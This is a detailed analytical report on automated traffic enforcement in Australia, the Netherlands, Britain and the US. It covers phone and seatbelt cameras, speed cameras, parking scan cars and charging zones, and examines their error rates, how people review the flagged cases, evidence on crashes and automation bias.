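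The main concern with pictures that show no suspected offence is privacy. In WA, the software permanently deletes every such image. In Sussex, no human sees the great majority of pictures. The system crops each flagged picture and hides the number plate, then at least two reviewers look at it before it goes to police officers, who decide whether to take action.

Deleting unflagged pictures protects drivers who have done nothing wrong, but it also leaves staff unable to count the phone users the software missed. They can count only how many flags were wrong, a limitation known as the selective labels problem. To estimate the number of misses, an agency would have to keep a random sample of unflagged pictures for a short time and have people check them, which would need a legal basis.

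### A measurement and a judgement

A technician can test a speed camera by driving past it at a known speed, and the authority can then subtract the amount by which the device tends to be off from every reading. It cannot correct a classifier's judgement that a driver is holding a phone by subtracting a fixed amount. A confidence score of 0.9 can be read as meaning that nine out of ten such drivers held a phone only if somebody has checked this on pictures from the same kind of camera, traffic and light. A classifier may do well on the examples its developers collected and badly on others, such as a black seat belt across a black shirt.

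The legal definition of an offence also makes detection difficult. In WA a driver may not have a phone resting on any part of the body, so a phone on the thigh is an offence and a phone on the seat beside it is not. A belt tucked under the arm is an offence even if it is buckled. Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026) reports that cameras in New South Wales (NSW) detected 126,728 seatbelt offences that led to fines in 2024–25. Of these, 88 per cent were for belts worn incorrectly, so over 110,000 fines depended on the position of the belt. WA later overturned some of its seatbelt fines after many appeals, according to 4X4 Australia's *Heavy handed AI seatbelt fines overturned in WA amid wave of appeals*.

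An agency can test a classifier on pictures that several people have labelled independently, then publish its rates of false positives and false negatives. The South Australian Government instead tells drivers that experience in other states has shown "consistent levels of accuracy", without giving a figure, and that the supplier must be able to prove its equipment's accreditation. Accreditation provides much of the assurance needed for a speed camera. For a phone-detection camera, it can show that the lens and clock work, but whether the object is a phone remains a matter of judgement in each case.

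In one respect the classifier is easier to supervise than speed detection, because a reviewer can see in a clear photograph whether the driver is holding a phone. A reviewer can't tell from a single photograph that a car was doing 62 rather than 52, and so has to trust the speed reading. Individual review therefore does more good for phones and seatbelts than for speed, as long as reviewers really look at the pictures.

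### What the phone and seatbelt cameras have caught

Western Australia issued 31,855 fines between 8 October and 8 November 2025, the first month after the warning period. WA Government's *Safety cameras catch WA's dangerous drivers* splits them into 12,288 for phones, 10,285 for seatbelts and 9,282 for speeding, worth a total of about A$13 million. Many of the seatbelt fines went to drivers whose passenger had worn the belt incorrectly. By late November 2026 the state had fined 300,000 drivers in 12 months, according to Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026). That is about 25,000 a month, roughly a fifth below the first month, even though the state added cameras during the year. Drivers may have changed their habits, but the cameras also moved, and some drivers on the Mitchell Freeway were getting cautions instead of fines.

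The Netherlands introduced the *focusflitser* ("focus flash"), a camera that detects only phone use, in May 2025. When the system detects a phone in a driver's hand, it sends the picture to an enforcement officer for review. If the officer agrees, the registered keeper receives a €430 fine, according to Security Management's *Eerste actieve focusflitser moet afleiding achter het stuur voorkomen*.

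These cameras accounted for about 73,000 of the 248,020 fines issued in the Netherlands in 2025 for using a phone in traffic, according to Dutch News' *Many more are caught using phone in traffic thanks to camera* (2026). The total was about 80,000 higher than in 2024, so the new cameras explain most of the increase. In a 2025 letter to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, the government said it expected to have 40 cameras in use by December 2025 and 50 in 2026, rotating over 300 sites. In the first four months of 2026, the cameras produced 79,014 fines, more than in all of 2025 and nearly 59 per cent of the phone offences the authorities recorded, according to Security Management's *Meer verkeersovertredingen geconstateerd voor gevaarlijk rijgedrag* (2026).

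British forces are still mostly running trials. Sussex Police began several weeks of camera use on 13 April 2026 and had published no results by mid-June. Cameras detected 458 offences in an earlier trial at two sites in early 2024. According to Sussex Police, 330 involved a driver without a seatbelt, 118 involved a phone and 10 involved both. Nobody was prosecuted in that trial, which was meant to show how drivers behave and how much office work the cameras would create.

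A trial in the West Midlands produced much larger numbers. *Two weeks, 19,000 road offences* (Musa, 2026) reports that cameras in Birmingham and Wolverhampton detected 17,225 potential seatbelt offences and 1,920 potential phone offences over two weeks. The mayor called the results shocking. These are only potential offences, and in Queensland only a small share of the software's flags led to a fine.

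The mix of offences also varies widely. The West Midlands cameras found nine seatbelt cases for every phone case, whereas WA issued slightly more phone fines than seatbelt fines in its first month. British and Australian drivers may behave differently, but the authorities also used different definitions and classifier thresholds, and counted offences at different stages. The totals are therefore weak evidence of which place has worse drivers. A comparison would require the number of vehicles that passed each camera and the number of offences left after review.

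### Whether drivers slow down

Offences often fall sharply at camera sites. Speeding dropped by 72 per cent at 15 of San Francisco's 33 camera locations, while the cameras issued 91,000 citations in five months. The WA Government's *Two new safety camera trailers rollout in Bunbury* records that the overall rate of offending in WA's Great Southern region fell by 82 per cent between June 2025 and July 2026, with phone offences down 85 per cent and seatbelt offences down 72 per cent. Fines replaced warnings during that period.

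Neither set of figures has a comparison group, so other causes may have contributed to the drops. Still, a camera could change this behaviour within months, and drops of this size are hard to explain by chance. But a driver who slows down for only 200 metres counts as a success at the camera, so measurements further along the road are needed to show how far past the camera the effect continues.

New York has the longest series. The average camera there issued 94 per cent fewer violations a day in 2023 than at the start of the programme in 2014, and NYC DOT treats this as a 94 per cent fall in speeding. But the 2014 average covers a handful of cameras and the 2023 average covers more than 2,200. If the city began with its worst streets, the average would have fallen as it added cameras on quieter streets, even if no driver had slowed down.

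Covered and fake number plates are the other problem, since the city cannot fine a car it cannot identify. Staff rejected about 10 per cent of camera events at the start and 45 per cent in 2023, largely because of plate fraud. If violations per camera fell to 6 per cent of their original level while the share of usable events fell from 90 to 55 per cent, then events per camera fell to 0.06 × 90 ÷ 55, or about 10 per cent of their original level. Correcting for rejected events therefore changes the estimated drop only slightly, from 94 to about 90 per cent. The change in the mix of streets could matter more, but measuring its effect would require following the same cameras over time.

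NYC DOT also reports that 74 per cent of the vehicles that received a violation in 2023 received no more than two that year, and concludes that drivers learn quickly. Some surely do, but half of the violations went to vehicles registered outside the city, and visitors who rarely pass a camera will receive few fines whether or not they change how they drive. Nearly 12,000 vehicles had more than 20 violations, and these were five times as likely as an ordinary vehicle to be in a crash that killed or severely injured someone. A flat fine of $50 evidently does not deter their drivers, and the city would like to fit their cars with devices that keep them to the speed limit.

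### Whether fewer people are hurt

The effect of cameras on crashes is harder to measure than their effect on speeds, because crashes are rare at any one place and vary a lot from year to year. Systematic reviews have generally found fewer crashes near speed cameras, but the size of the reduction differs widely between studies, and researchers have rarely been able to choose camera sites at random.

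The main difficulty in evaluating cameras is regression to the mean. If 1,000 stretches of road are all equally dangerous, with an average of five injuries a year, about 32 of them will have ten or more in a given year by chance alone. If the city puts cameras on those 32, they will average about five injuries the next year, and the cameras will seem to have halved the number even if they had no effect. Any agency that sensibly chooses sites by their crash record runs into this problem when it evaluates the results.

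NYC DOT compared the places where it installed cameras in 2022 with stretches of the same roads more than a quarter of a mile from any camera. It counted injuries and deaths between 6 am and 10 pm within a quarter of a mile of each new camera, in 2021 and in 2023.

| | 2021 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New camera corridors | 1,085 | 1,052 | −3.0% |
| Control corridors | 3,068 | 3,415 | +11.3% |

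The agency adds the two percentages and reports 14 per cent fewer injuries and deaths. Strictly, the reduction was 13 per cent, compared with the total of about 1,208 that the camera corridors would have had in 2023 if they had followed the trend of the controls. Treating each injury as an independent event gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 21 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger because one crash can injure several people, so the injuries are not all independent.

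Pedestrian injuries rose by 2 per cent near the cameras and 16 per cent on the control stretches, while cyclist injuries rose by 6 and 34 per cent respectively. Injuries to people on e-bikes, mopeds and similar vehicles rose slightly more near the cameras than on the control stretches.

The control group accounts for citywide changes, such as the rise in reckless driving after the pandemic, but not for regression to the mean. The law required the agency to put cameras where speeds and crashes were worst, and the control stretches were not chosen that way. Comparing the camera sites with places that had equally bad records but no camera would help, as would using several years of data from before the cameras were installed. NYC DOT says a multi-year analysis will give a clearer picture.

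The cameras may also have shifted crashes to the control stretches, if drivers brake for the camera and then speed up to make up the time. All the corridors together had 7.6 per cent more injuries in 2023 than in 2021. The table would look the same if the cameras had no overall benefit and moved 115 injuries a year down the road. But drivers who know about the cameras may instead slow down along the whole road, in which case the controls benefit too and the comparison understates the effect.

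A better test came in August 2022, when the state allowed the city to run its existing cameras at night and at weekends. The city had already chosen the sites, so it could not have picked them because of a run of crashes just before the change. NYC DOT compared injuries in the year before and the year after the change, both in the new hours and in the daytime hours when the cameras had already been on.

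| Change in injuries | Nights and weekends | Weekday daytime |
|---|---|---|
| Camera locations | −7.6% | +3.7% |
| Control locations | +1.4% | +5.6% |

In the new hours, injuries at camera locations were about 9 per cent lower relative to the controls. They were also slightly lower relative to the controls in the daytime, when nothing had changed, and adjusting for this leaves a reduction of about 7 per cent. There is little sign that crashes moved to the control locations, since injuries there rose less in the new hours than in the daytime. This is decent evidence that switching on a speed camera prevents some injuries, although it comes from the agency that runs the programme and covers only one year before and one year after the change.

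There is much less evidence on how phone and seatbelt cameras affect injuries. The WA Government notes that seatbelt-related deaths fell to 13.8 per cent of motor vehicle deaths a year after the cameras were introduced, against a ten-year average of 23 per cent. But that share can also fall if other deaths rise. 6PR's *‘Horror year’* (2026) reports that WA had recorded 186 road deaths by mid-November 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid* (2026) reports that Dutch road deaths rose by 84 to 759 in 2025, the year the phone cameras were introduced.

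These totals do not show that the cameras failed, either. The Dutch cameras were used at about a dozen places for part of the year, so they could hardly have changed a national figure that also depends on traffic, weather and the number of older cyclists. A useful study would compare injuries on the roads where the trailers stood with those on similar roads without them. Agencies that rotate their cameras could make this comparison easy by choosing some of the sites at random.

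## Number-plate checks for parking, congestion and emission zones

An unpaid parking charge, unlike a phone in a driver's hand, cannot be seen in a photograph. The evidence for it is a missing entry in a database, so the fine depends on the records as much as on the camera.

The Netherlands has the best-documented system. At least 40 municipalities use scan cars, which carry cameras that read the plates of parked vehicles. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, estimates in *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026) that these cars make 250 to 375 million scans a year, leading to 3 to 5 million fines. It extrapolated these rough figures from a survey of nine municipalities. In the two biggest cities surveyed, the yearly number of fines equals 55 and 80 per cent of the population. The number of areas with paid parking has grown by half in recent years, according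 to EenVandaag's *Mag de gemeente dit zomaar doen?* (2026).

### From the scan to the fine

Enforcement teams decide where the scan cars go. Some use planning software that sends the cars more often to streets with many past fines, which could create a feedback loop. Suppliers told the authority that they counter this by giving every district a minimum number of checks.

One supplier says a scan car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour. The driver repeatedly switches the cameras on and off with paddles on the steering wheel to avoid photographing oncoming traffic. A computer in the car reads each plate and looks it up in the National Parking Register, the RDW's database of permits and one-off payments. If the vehicle has a right to park, the system deletes the pictures and data at once. If not, it sends them to the municipality or its contractor.

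In all nine municipalities, a person assesses the unmatched cars before a fine goes out. The authority describes three models:

- Fully remote: staff in a closed office look at the pictures, often together with the colour and model that belong to the plate, and click to fine or not.
- Hybrid: staff do the same, but send an officer to the car if they are unsure.
- On the spot: an officer always goes to the car, checks the register again and decides there.

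The study's main text lists four municipalities with remote review, three with hybrid review and two with checks on the spot, while its appendix lists five with remote review, four with hybrid review and none with checks on the spot. Remote review is the most common in both. Reviewers have no time limit, but the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 reported that they review dozens of pictures a minute. Even at 20 a minute, they would spend only three seconds on each picture, which could easily lead to automation bias.

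Legally, the fine is a tax assessment for the unpaid parking charge plus the cost of collecting it. National rules capped the collection cost at €78.80 at the time of the survey. A municipality may not take in more from these assessments than it spends on enforcement. The Wahv does not apply, so drivers may have only 14 days to pay, compared with eight weeks for a traffic fine.

### Why correct readings lead to wrong fines

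Even if the software reads every plate correctly, some drivers without a payment on record have done nothing wrong. They may be loading a van or waiting for a passenger. An officer on foot can walk round the vehicle and see this, but a passing camera takes only a few still pictures.

Disabled parking permits cause a similar problem. The Dutch permit is a paper card placed behind the windscreen. It belongs to a person, not a car, so the register has no entry for it by default. A remote reviewer may miss the card in the pictures. Since 2024, holders have been able to link their card to up to three plates through an app, but they need a digital identity and some skill with a phone.

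Other errors start in the records. A payment may be missing because a computer system was down, or a driver may have typed the wrong plate into a parking app. Permits that cover several vehicles also cause problems. In Groningen, a business can link up to five plates to its parking account but has to activate the right one, and forgetting to do so costs €82. In June 2026 the city refused to change the system, arguing that many of these businesses had chosen not to buy extra permits, according to OOG Groningen's *Geen actie uit Stadhuis tegen ‘vinkjesboete’* (2026). A Zwolle resident with a permit and two cars received fines of €81 on two successive days. The court in his case ruled that permit holders must activate the right plate themselves, according to Gemeente.nu's *Vergunninghouder moet zelf juiste kenteken activeren* (2026).

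Amsterdam is more lenient and cancels some fines where the driver paid for the wrong plate, according to LINDA., a Dutch magazine. The same mistake can therefore lead to a successful objection in one city but not in another. This makes it hard to compare cities by the share of objections they uphold, which the magazine puts at 75 per cent in Utrecht and Rotterdam, 66 per cent in Amsterdam and 37 per cent in The Hague.

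The software occasionally misreads a plate, for example because of a dent. If this happens once in 1,000 scans, it adds about one false flag, because the misread number will usually have no right to park. The same 1,000 scans produce only about 11 fines, so misreads could cause a noticeable share of them if reviewers did not compare the car in the picture with the colour and model on record. That check is less useful against a cloned plate, which a criminal has copied from a similar car. Environment and Traffic Adjudicators' *Annual Report 2024* lists cloning among the recurring issues in London appeals.

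### Two error rates from one example

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns municipalities against treating the accuracy of the plate reader as the accuracy of the whole process. In its example, which uses average figures from the survey, 11 of 1,000 scans lead to a fine. Two of the people fined object, and one succeeds. The authority assumes that one more fine is wrong but that its recipient does not object.

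Nine fines are then correct and two are wrong. The false positive rate is only 0.2 per cent, because 2 of the 991 compliant cars were fined, but the false discovery rate is 18 per cent, because 2 of the 11 fines were wrong.

The authority gives the second figure as 15 per cent. It applies the 0.2 per cent rate to 370 million scans to get about 750,000 wrong fines, which is 15 per cent of 5 million fines. Five million fines from 370 million scans is about one fine per 75 scans, or 13.3 per 1,000. The authority uses that ratio elsewhere in the study, but its example has 11 fines per 1,000 scans. The table shows the effect of this difference.

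| | 11 fines per 1,000 scans | 1 fine per 75 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a year | 370 million | 370 million |
| Fines | 4.07 million | 4.93 million |
| Wrong fines, at 2 per 1,000 scans | 740,000 | 740,000 |
| False discovery rate | 18% | 15% |

The assumption about uncontested fines affects the estimate more than this discrepancy does. If every recipient of a wrong fine objected, the rate in the example would be 1 in 11, or 9 per cent, close to the roughly 10 per cent of fines that the surveyed municipalities cancelled after an objection. If two wrong fines went uncontested instead of one, the rate would be 27 per cent. Municipalities also cancelled some correct fines out of leniency, which makes the share of wrong fines lower than the cancellations suggest.

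A municipality can find out how many uncontested fines were wrong only by investigating a random sample of them. If it checked 400 and found that 10 per cent were wrong, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. Staff would have to ask the drivers what happened, because the pictures may not show that someone was unloading.

The authority could not determine whether scan cars make more mistakes per fine than officers on foot, because the municipalities' data were incomplete. It nevertheless concluded that scan cars have sharply increased the share of wrong fines, which the survey cannot support. An increase in the number of wrong fines is much more likely, since a scan car checks far more vehicles. A city with remote review could test part of the question by sending officers to a random sample of flagged cars and comparing their decisions with those of the office staff.

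### Many fines for one mistake

A driver who found a ticket under the windscreen wiper could correct the problem the same day, but a scan-car fine arrives by post days later, when the scan car may already have passed several more times. One driver told the municipality about a new number plate, but the municipality failed to record the change properly. The driver soon received nine wrongful fines and had the car clamped, and had to object to each fine separately.

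If a scan car passes every day and the first letter takes five days to arrive, one mistake leads to five fines, totalling €394. In January 2025, seven of the nine municipalities required people to pay even while an objection was pending, though some have since changed this. One of the big cities may clamp a car with more than five unpaid fines. The owner then has 24 hours to pay them all, plus €158 for the clamp, before the city tows the car away for another €461.

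Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends circuit breakers, automatic limits that interrupt the process when fines pile up on one plate. Five of the nine municipalities had one, three did not, and one gave an unclear answer. One big city stops the process after three fines in two weeks and investigates. Another sets a daily limit of five. A driver there who parks in different places could receive 15 fines totalling €1,182 in under three days, although permit holders get an earlier check. The authority considers such a high limit plainly inadequate. It would set the limit by first deciding the largest debt a driver should be able to build up before the municipality has to step in.

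Some companies also do a night run, a second check of the unmatched plates after the computer systems have had time to update. This picks up late data with little added delay, since the penalty letter takes days anyway, but it does not help someone who has a paper permit or was unloading a van.

Audits could show whether such measures work, but only one municipality reported both an internal and an external audit. Transparency was also poor. None of the nine mentioned the scan car in the notice, and only one told recipients that they could request the pictures. By December 2025, a year after the authority first wrote to them, more than half had still not listed their scan cars in the national algorithm register. The authority announced a check of all municipalities for 1 July 2026. The Algorithm Register's *Scanauto* page shows that Breda last changed its entry the day before that date. Breda's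 scan cars also check waste collection, and the authority wants a new risk assessment whenever a municipality adds such a task.

The national government leaves these checks to the municipalities. As interior minister, Heerma (2026) told parliament in *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)* that municipalities are responsible for reducing errors. He did not know which municipalities use scan cars, so he could not compare their income from fines before and after they started using them.

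### London's charging zones

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, uses the same kind of check on moving cars. It charges drivers to enter the city centre, to use the Silvertown and Blackwall tunnels, and to drive older, more polluting vehicles in the Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ), which covers all of London. The ULEZ charge is £12.50 a day, and the penalty for not paying is £180, halved if paid within 14 days, according to the BBC's *Nearly all Ulez fine evaders are persistent*. The congestion charge for the city centre rose to £18 a day in January 2026.

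TfL issued almost a million penalty notices in 2024, according to the BBC's *London drivers pay more than £70m in Ulez fines*, although saboteurs had disabled some cameras. Highways reported that the tunnel charges, which began in April 2025, had led to another 630,184 by 17 November that year. Both figures are far below the 9.46 million penalties for parking, bus-lane and moving-traffic offences that Moran (2025), in *Over 9.4m PCNs now issued in London annually*, counted across London for 2024–25.

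The vehicle's keeper first challenges a penalty with Transport for London (TfL). Older figures, which TfL released after a 2021 request, allow a rough comparison with the Netherlands.

| | Congestion charge | ULEZ |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties issued | 727,013 | 594,844 |
| Challenges received | 118,840 | 84,864 |
| Challenges accepted | 78,709 | 45,502 |
| Accepted challenges as a share of penalties | 10.8% | 7.6% |

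These shares are close to the Dutch 10 per cent, and uncontested errors and leniency distort them in the same way.

If TfL rejects the challenge, the keeper can appeal to an independent tribunal. The Road User Charging Adjudicators' *Annual report 2025-26* records 22,420 appeals, up from 18,492 a year earlier. Keepers won 38.5 per cent of the cases decided, mostly because TfL did not contest them. They won only about 12 per cent of the cases it did contest. TfL evidently drops many weak cases at this stage that it could have dropped when the keeper first complained. In one case from May 2026, a woman said she had sent TfL evidence that the car in the pictures was not hers and had received no reply. TfL agreed to cancel the penalty after she complained to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (*Transport for London (25 024 750)*, 2026).

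The tribunal's adjudicators may allow an appeal only on six statutory grounds, such as that the keeper had already paid or that somebody took the car without consent. Honest mistakes, such as entering the wrong plate or date, are not among them, and neither is illness or not knowing about the charge. TfL may take such circumstances into account, but it does not have to.

Outsiders need the number of penalties to check the error rate for a given period, and they cannot always get it. In *Transport for London* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, which rules on freedom-of-information disputes in Britain, decided that Transport for London could withhold the number for the period in question.

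A small group owes most of the unpaid penalty debt. Transport for London reports that people with at least four open notices owe 94 per cent of the outstanding debt on British-issued ULEZ penalties, and that more than 97 per cent of vehicles seen in the zone meet the emission standards.

Foreign vehicles need a separate procedure. If TfL's system wrongly lists a foreign car as too polluting, the driver must register it and provide evidence of its emissions. GB News' *TfL may be forced to pay millions in wrongly issued Ulez fines* reports that TfL agreed to settle a Dutch claim over its fines. The claimant had argued, among other things, that TfL unlawfully issued the fines in euros instead of pounds.

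### Stockholm and Florence

Stockholm avoids many of these errors because drivers do not have to pay in advance or report their journey. Cameras record each car that passes a control point, and the Swedish Transport Agency sends the keeper a monthly bill for the congestion tax. Drivers cannot enter the wrong plate or date, and those who have never heard of the tax still receive a bill. The agency adds a surcharge only if the keeper does not pay it. If the software misreads a plate, the agency bills the wrong person for one passage, whereas in London that person would face a £180 penalty. Foreign cars are also liable, so the agency still has to trace their keepers abroad.

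Florence, like many Italian cities, has a restricted traffic zone. Only authorised vehicles may enter during certain hours, and cameras at the entrances check each plate against a list. Hotels can add their guests' cars to the list, so a guest may be fined because a receptionist forgot to do it or mistyped the plate. If the car is hired, the notice goes first to the rental company and may take months to reach the driver. A tourist who drives past the same camera every morning can therefore run up a series of fines without knowing it.

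Dutch cities have car-free centres and environmental zones that certain vehicles may not enter. Recorded violations of these entry bans fell from 117,893 in the first four months of 2024 to 62,533 in the same months of 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2025). Drivers may have learned where the zones are, but a change in the amount of enforcement could also explain the drop.

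## Human review and the number of fines issued without it

According to official accounts, a person looks at the picture before any camera fine is issued in the Netherlands, Queensland and New South Wales, so the number of unreviewed camera fines there is zero. Several other programmes publish their totals without describing how they review cases. If none of them reviewed any cases, they would add about 2.5 million unreviewed fines a year. A worldwide figure would also need counts from France, Russia, China, India and Ukraine, whose camera programmes could easily issue more fines than all of these together.

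### What counts as an automated fine

A traffic fine may be called automated because a device detected the offence, because the keeper received the fine without anyone stopping the car, or because no official reviewed the case. The number of automated fines varies greatly between these definitions. CJIB's *Overtredingen 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften (Wahv), ofwel Wet Mulder* counts 7,570,861 Dutch traffic fines in 2025. Officers stopped the driver in 589,281 cases, and the other fines were based on the number plate. De Wilde and Nauta estimate that a device detects the offence in about 75 per cent of cases, and the table applies that share to the 2025 total.

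| What happened | Fines in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software set the amount | 7.57 million | 100% |
| The fine went to the keeper without a stop | 6.98 million | 92% |
| A device detected the offence | about 5.7 million | about 75% |
| No official judged the case | none, officially | 0% |

About 1.3 million fines a year therefore go to vehicle keepers even though no device detected the offence. Many of these come from officers who saw a badly parked car or could not stop a moving one. Conversely, de Wilde and Nauta count handheld laser gun readings as automatic detection, even though an officer at the roadside has to aim the gun.

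According to the evaluation, CJIB officers judge every flash photo, so no system turns one into a fine by itself, even though people in the field speak of "automatic enforcement".

Software sets the amount of every Dutch fine, including those where an officer spoke to the driver. The officer enters what happened and the offence code, and the CJIB's computer looks up the tariff. For a car driving 10 km/h too fast in a built-up area, this is €90, plus €9 in administrative costs. The officer can see the amount on the handheld device and tell the driver, but cannot change it.

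The distinction matters in law, because the restrictions on fully automated decisions depend on whether a person judged the case. It also matters for errors, because a reviewer can reject a picture that shows the wrong car but is much less likely to notice a mistake in the data attached to it. In 2024 a technical fault made enforcement bodies send the CJIB many speeding cases that wrongly listed the road as a *woonerf*, a residential street where cars must drive at walking pace. The CJIB recorded 20,300 speeding fines on such streets that year, up from 44 the year before. It had posted most of the wrong fines before the authorities withdrew them and resubmitted the data.

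Review is weakest for fines that involve no photograph. Dutch authorities issued 103,482 fines for uninsured vehicles in 2024, many of them from the RDW's comparison of registers. An RDW officer decides on each register fine, after a check for later developments such as the keeper's death, but mostly looks at the same database entries that the software compared. If this does not count as individual review, the number of Dutch fines issued without it is up to about 100,000, plus the fines for missed roadworthiness tests.

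### Yearly totals and the kind of review

Cameras also dominate traffic enforcement in Britain and Australia. In 2024, automated systems issued more than 80 per cent of Australia's fines for speeding, phone use, seatbelt offences and running red lights, according to an Australian Financial Review finding reported by the motoring site WhichCar.

*Fixed Penalty Notices* (2025), a reply by the Police Service of Northern Ireland to an information request, lists 33,912 penalties from cameras in 2024 and 10,787 from officers, so cameras produced 76 per cent of the total. Of the camera penalties, only 134 came from fixed speed cameras and the rest from mobile, average-speed and red-light cameras.

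The United States has no national count. According to ConsumerAffairs, 19 states and Washington, D.C., permit speed cameras, ten states prohibit them, and no federal agency tracks the revenue. Programmes also count different things. Carscoops cites a Virginia State Police report that lists 957,780 violations recorded by speed cameras in 2025 and 607,899 successful prosecutions. Some of the other 37 per cent may be tickets that drivers contested or had not yet paid, and the article uses "tickets" for both numbers, so the difference does not show how many violations reviewers rejected.

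The table gives the latest total for each programme and the review its operators describe. The New South Wales figures come from *AI road cameras rake in $100m as drivers fight fines* (Collis, 2026), and the Victorian figures come from the Victorian Government.

| Place and period | Fines | Camera share | Review before the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, traffic, 2025 | 7.57 million | about 75% (all devices) | Every camera picture |
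| Netherlands, scan cars, yearly estimate | 3 to 5 million | 100% | Every unmatched car, in the municipalities surveyed |
| New South Wales, phones and seatbelts, 2024–25 | about 256,000 | 100% | Every flagged image |
| Queensland, phones and seatbelts, 2024 | 114,000 | 100% | Every flagged image, in two stages |
| Victoria, July–September 2025 | 309,579 | 100% | "Verification", extent not described |
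| Northern Ireland, 2024 | 44,699 | 76% | Not described |
| Virginia, speed cameras, 2025 | 607,899 to 957,780 | 100% | Not described |
| New York State, roadworks, April 2023–December 2025 | over 600,000 | 100% | Not described |

None of these programmes reports reviewing only a sample of cases before issuing fines. In the Australian phone and seatbelt programmes, software alone clears the great majority of drivers, so most decisions made without human review are decisions not to fine.

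The number of fines these programmes issue without human review could be as low as zero, if every operator checks each case but does not mention it. The upper bound assumes that the programmes in the last four rows involve no review. Victoria's speeding and red-light cameras led to 931,457 fines in the first nine months of 2025, or about 1.24 million a year at that rate, and its phone and seatbelt cameras add about 64,000. Northern Ireland adds 34,000, Virginia at most 958,000 and New York's roadworks programme about 218,000 a year, for a total of roughly 2.5 million. That total is almost certainly too high, because the Victorian Government attributes the delay between offence and fine to "rigorous verification procedures", and American law may require an agency to review the evidence.

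A glance of a few seconds arguably does not count as a review. If all the reviewers in the table only glanced at their pictures, the upper bound on fines issued without review would rise to between 12 and 14 million a year, most of them Dutch. The estimate therefore depends far more on how reviewers work than on the gaps in the published figures for these places.

The table also omits the systems most likely to have no review. FHWA reports that some countries have automated the whole process of issuing a fine, so the worldwide number of fines issued without review is above zero. National laws are only a rough guide to where these systems are. Spain permits automated labour fines but has never switched its system on. China requires each record to be checked, but the requirement does not show how carefully this is done.

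### How often reviewers say no

Cases rejected by reviewers are one sign that human review has an effect. Queensland has published counts for two successive stages, while New South Wales has published counts only for seatbelt cases.

| Reviewers | Cases received | Cases passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland, contractor's staff, 2024 | 2,700,000 | 137,000 | 95% |
| Queensland, revenue office, 2024 | 137,000 | 114,000 | 17% |
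| New South Wales, seatbelts | 85,328 | 72,104 | 15% |

The Queensland figures are the better evidence, because the Queensland Audit Office compiled them and reported each stage separately. The contractor's staff rejected 19 of every 20 flags, so they were plainly not approving whatever the software proposed. Two officials at the revenue office then reviewed each remaining case and dropped one in six.

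The New South Wales figure needs more care because Collis rounds the rejection rate up to 16 per cent and attributes it to "parliamentary data" without identifying the document. The article also gives conflicting totals for seatbelt fines over the same period. It reports 72,104 for the first year of enforcement, which began on 1 July 2024, but more than 126,000 for the financial year that began on the same day.

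The smaller number probably covers only the first six months. Seniors Discount Club's *Are the new seatbelt fines fair?*, an article on a website for older Australians, cites state revenue figures of over 70,000 seatbelt fines from July to December 2024. The daily rates are also consistent with a six-month total. NSW Government's *Seatbelt cameras reveal alarming rate of offences* reports more than 11,400 penalties in the first 21 days, or about 540 a day. If 72,104 is the half-year total, the average was 392 a day up to December and about 300 a day in the following six months, a believable decline as drivers learned about the cameras. The rejection rate doesn't change if the number of flags covers the same six months.

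The meaning of "flagged" is also unclear. Reviewers in New South Wales rejected about as many cases as Queensland's revenue office, which sees only the cases that the contractor's staff have passed on. The 85,328 may likewise exclude pictures that someone had already discarded, or the software in New South Wales may use a much higher threshold. Without knowing which, readers cannot use the 15 per cent to compare the accuracy of the two states' software.

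The reason for a rejection matters too. New York City's high rejection rate mostly reflects cars that staff cannot identify. Rejecting an unreadable plate takes less attention than noticing that the black object in a driver's hand is a wallet rather than a phone.

### What a rejection rate leaves open

Reviewers who reject 15 per cent of flags may still approve many wrong ones, and the published rejection rate does not show how many. Suppose that every flag the New South Wales reviewers rejected was a software mistake, and that they approved a share *m* of all the software's mistakes. They rejected 13,224 flags, so the number of wrong fines is 13,224 × *m* ÷ (1 − *m*). If they approved 2 per cent of the mistakes, 270 fines were wrong, or 0.4 per cent of the 72,104 issued. If they approved 20 per cent, 3,306 were wrong, or 4.6 per cent.

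An agency could estimate *m* by slipping pictures of drivers known to be innocent into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they approve. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If reviewers wrongly approved 20 of 1,000 test pictures, the estimate would be 2 per cent, give or take about 1 percentage point. The test pictures would have to look like the software's real mistakes, because a picture of an empty hand on a steering wheel is easy to reject.

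Queensland's transport department instead audits each week whether the software's results agree with human assessments. This is a sensible way to improve the software, but it cannot measure how often the reviewers are wrong because it uses their assessments as the correct answers.

A second reviewer reduces wrongful fines if the two judge independently. If each wrongly approves fines for 5 per cent of innocent drivers and both must agree before a fine is issued, only 0.25 per cent of innocent drivers are fined. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer can see the first's decision, or if a blurry picture misleads both, which is likely because they review the same picture.

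The Australian states have published little on the other obvious check, which is how many fines fail after a challenge. In February 2025 a member of the Queensland parliament asked for the seatbelt software's false positive and false negative rates and the share of fines that drivers contested successfully. The transport minister's reply, in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), gives no figures and refers the member to the Treasurer. The auditors' count of 114,000 fines, published that September, includes fines that the state later withdrew.

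According to Collis, New South Wales has not released rejection rates for phone cameras or said how many camera fines were withdrawn or overturned in court. The public has only anecdotes about mistaken fines. Avinash Singh, a defence lawyer quoted in the article, says his firm has recently acted in cases where the "phone" was a wallet, a glasses case or a battery pack. He earns money from such cases, and they don't show how common the mistake is. But if he is right, trained staff reviewed and approved those pictures.

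### Evidence on automation bias

Much of the experimental work on automation bias comes from aviation. In flight-simulator experiments, researchers gave some participants a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others monitored the instruments without one. The computer was usually right but sometimes failed. When it failed to report an event, participants who had it missed the event more often than participants who didn't. Some also followed a wrong recommendation that the other instruments contradicted.

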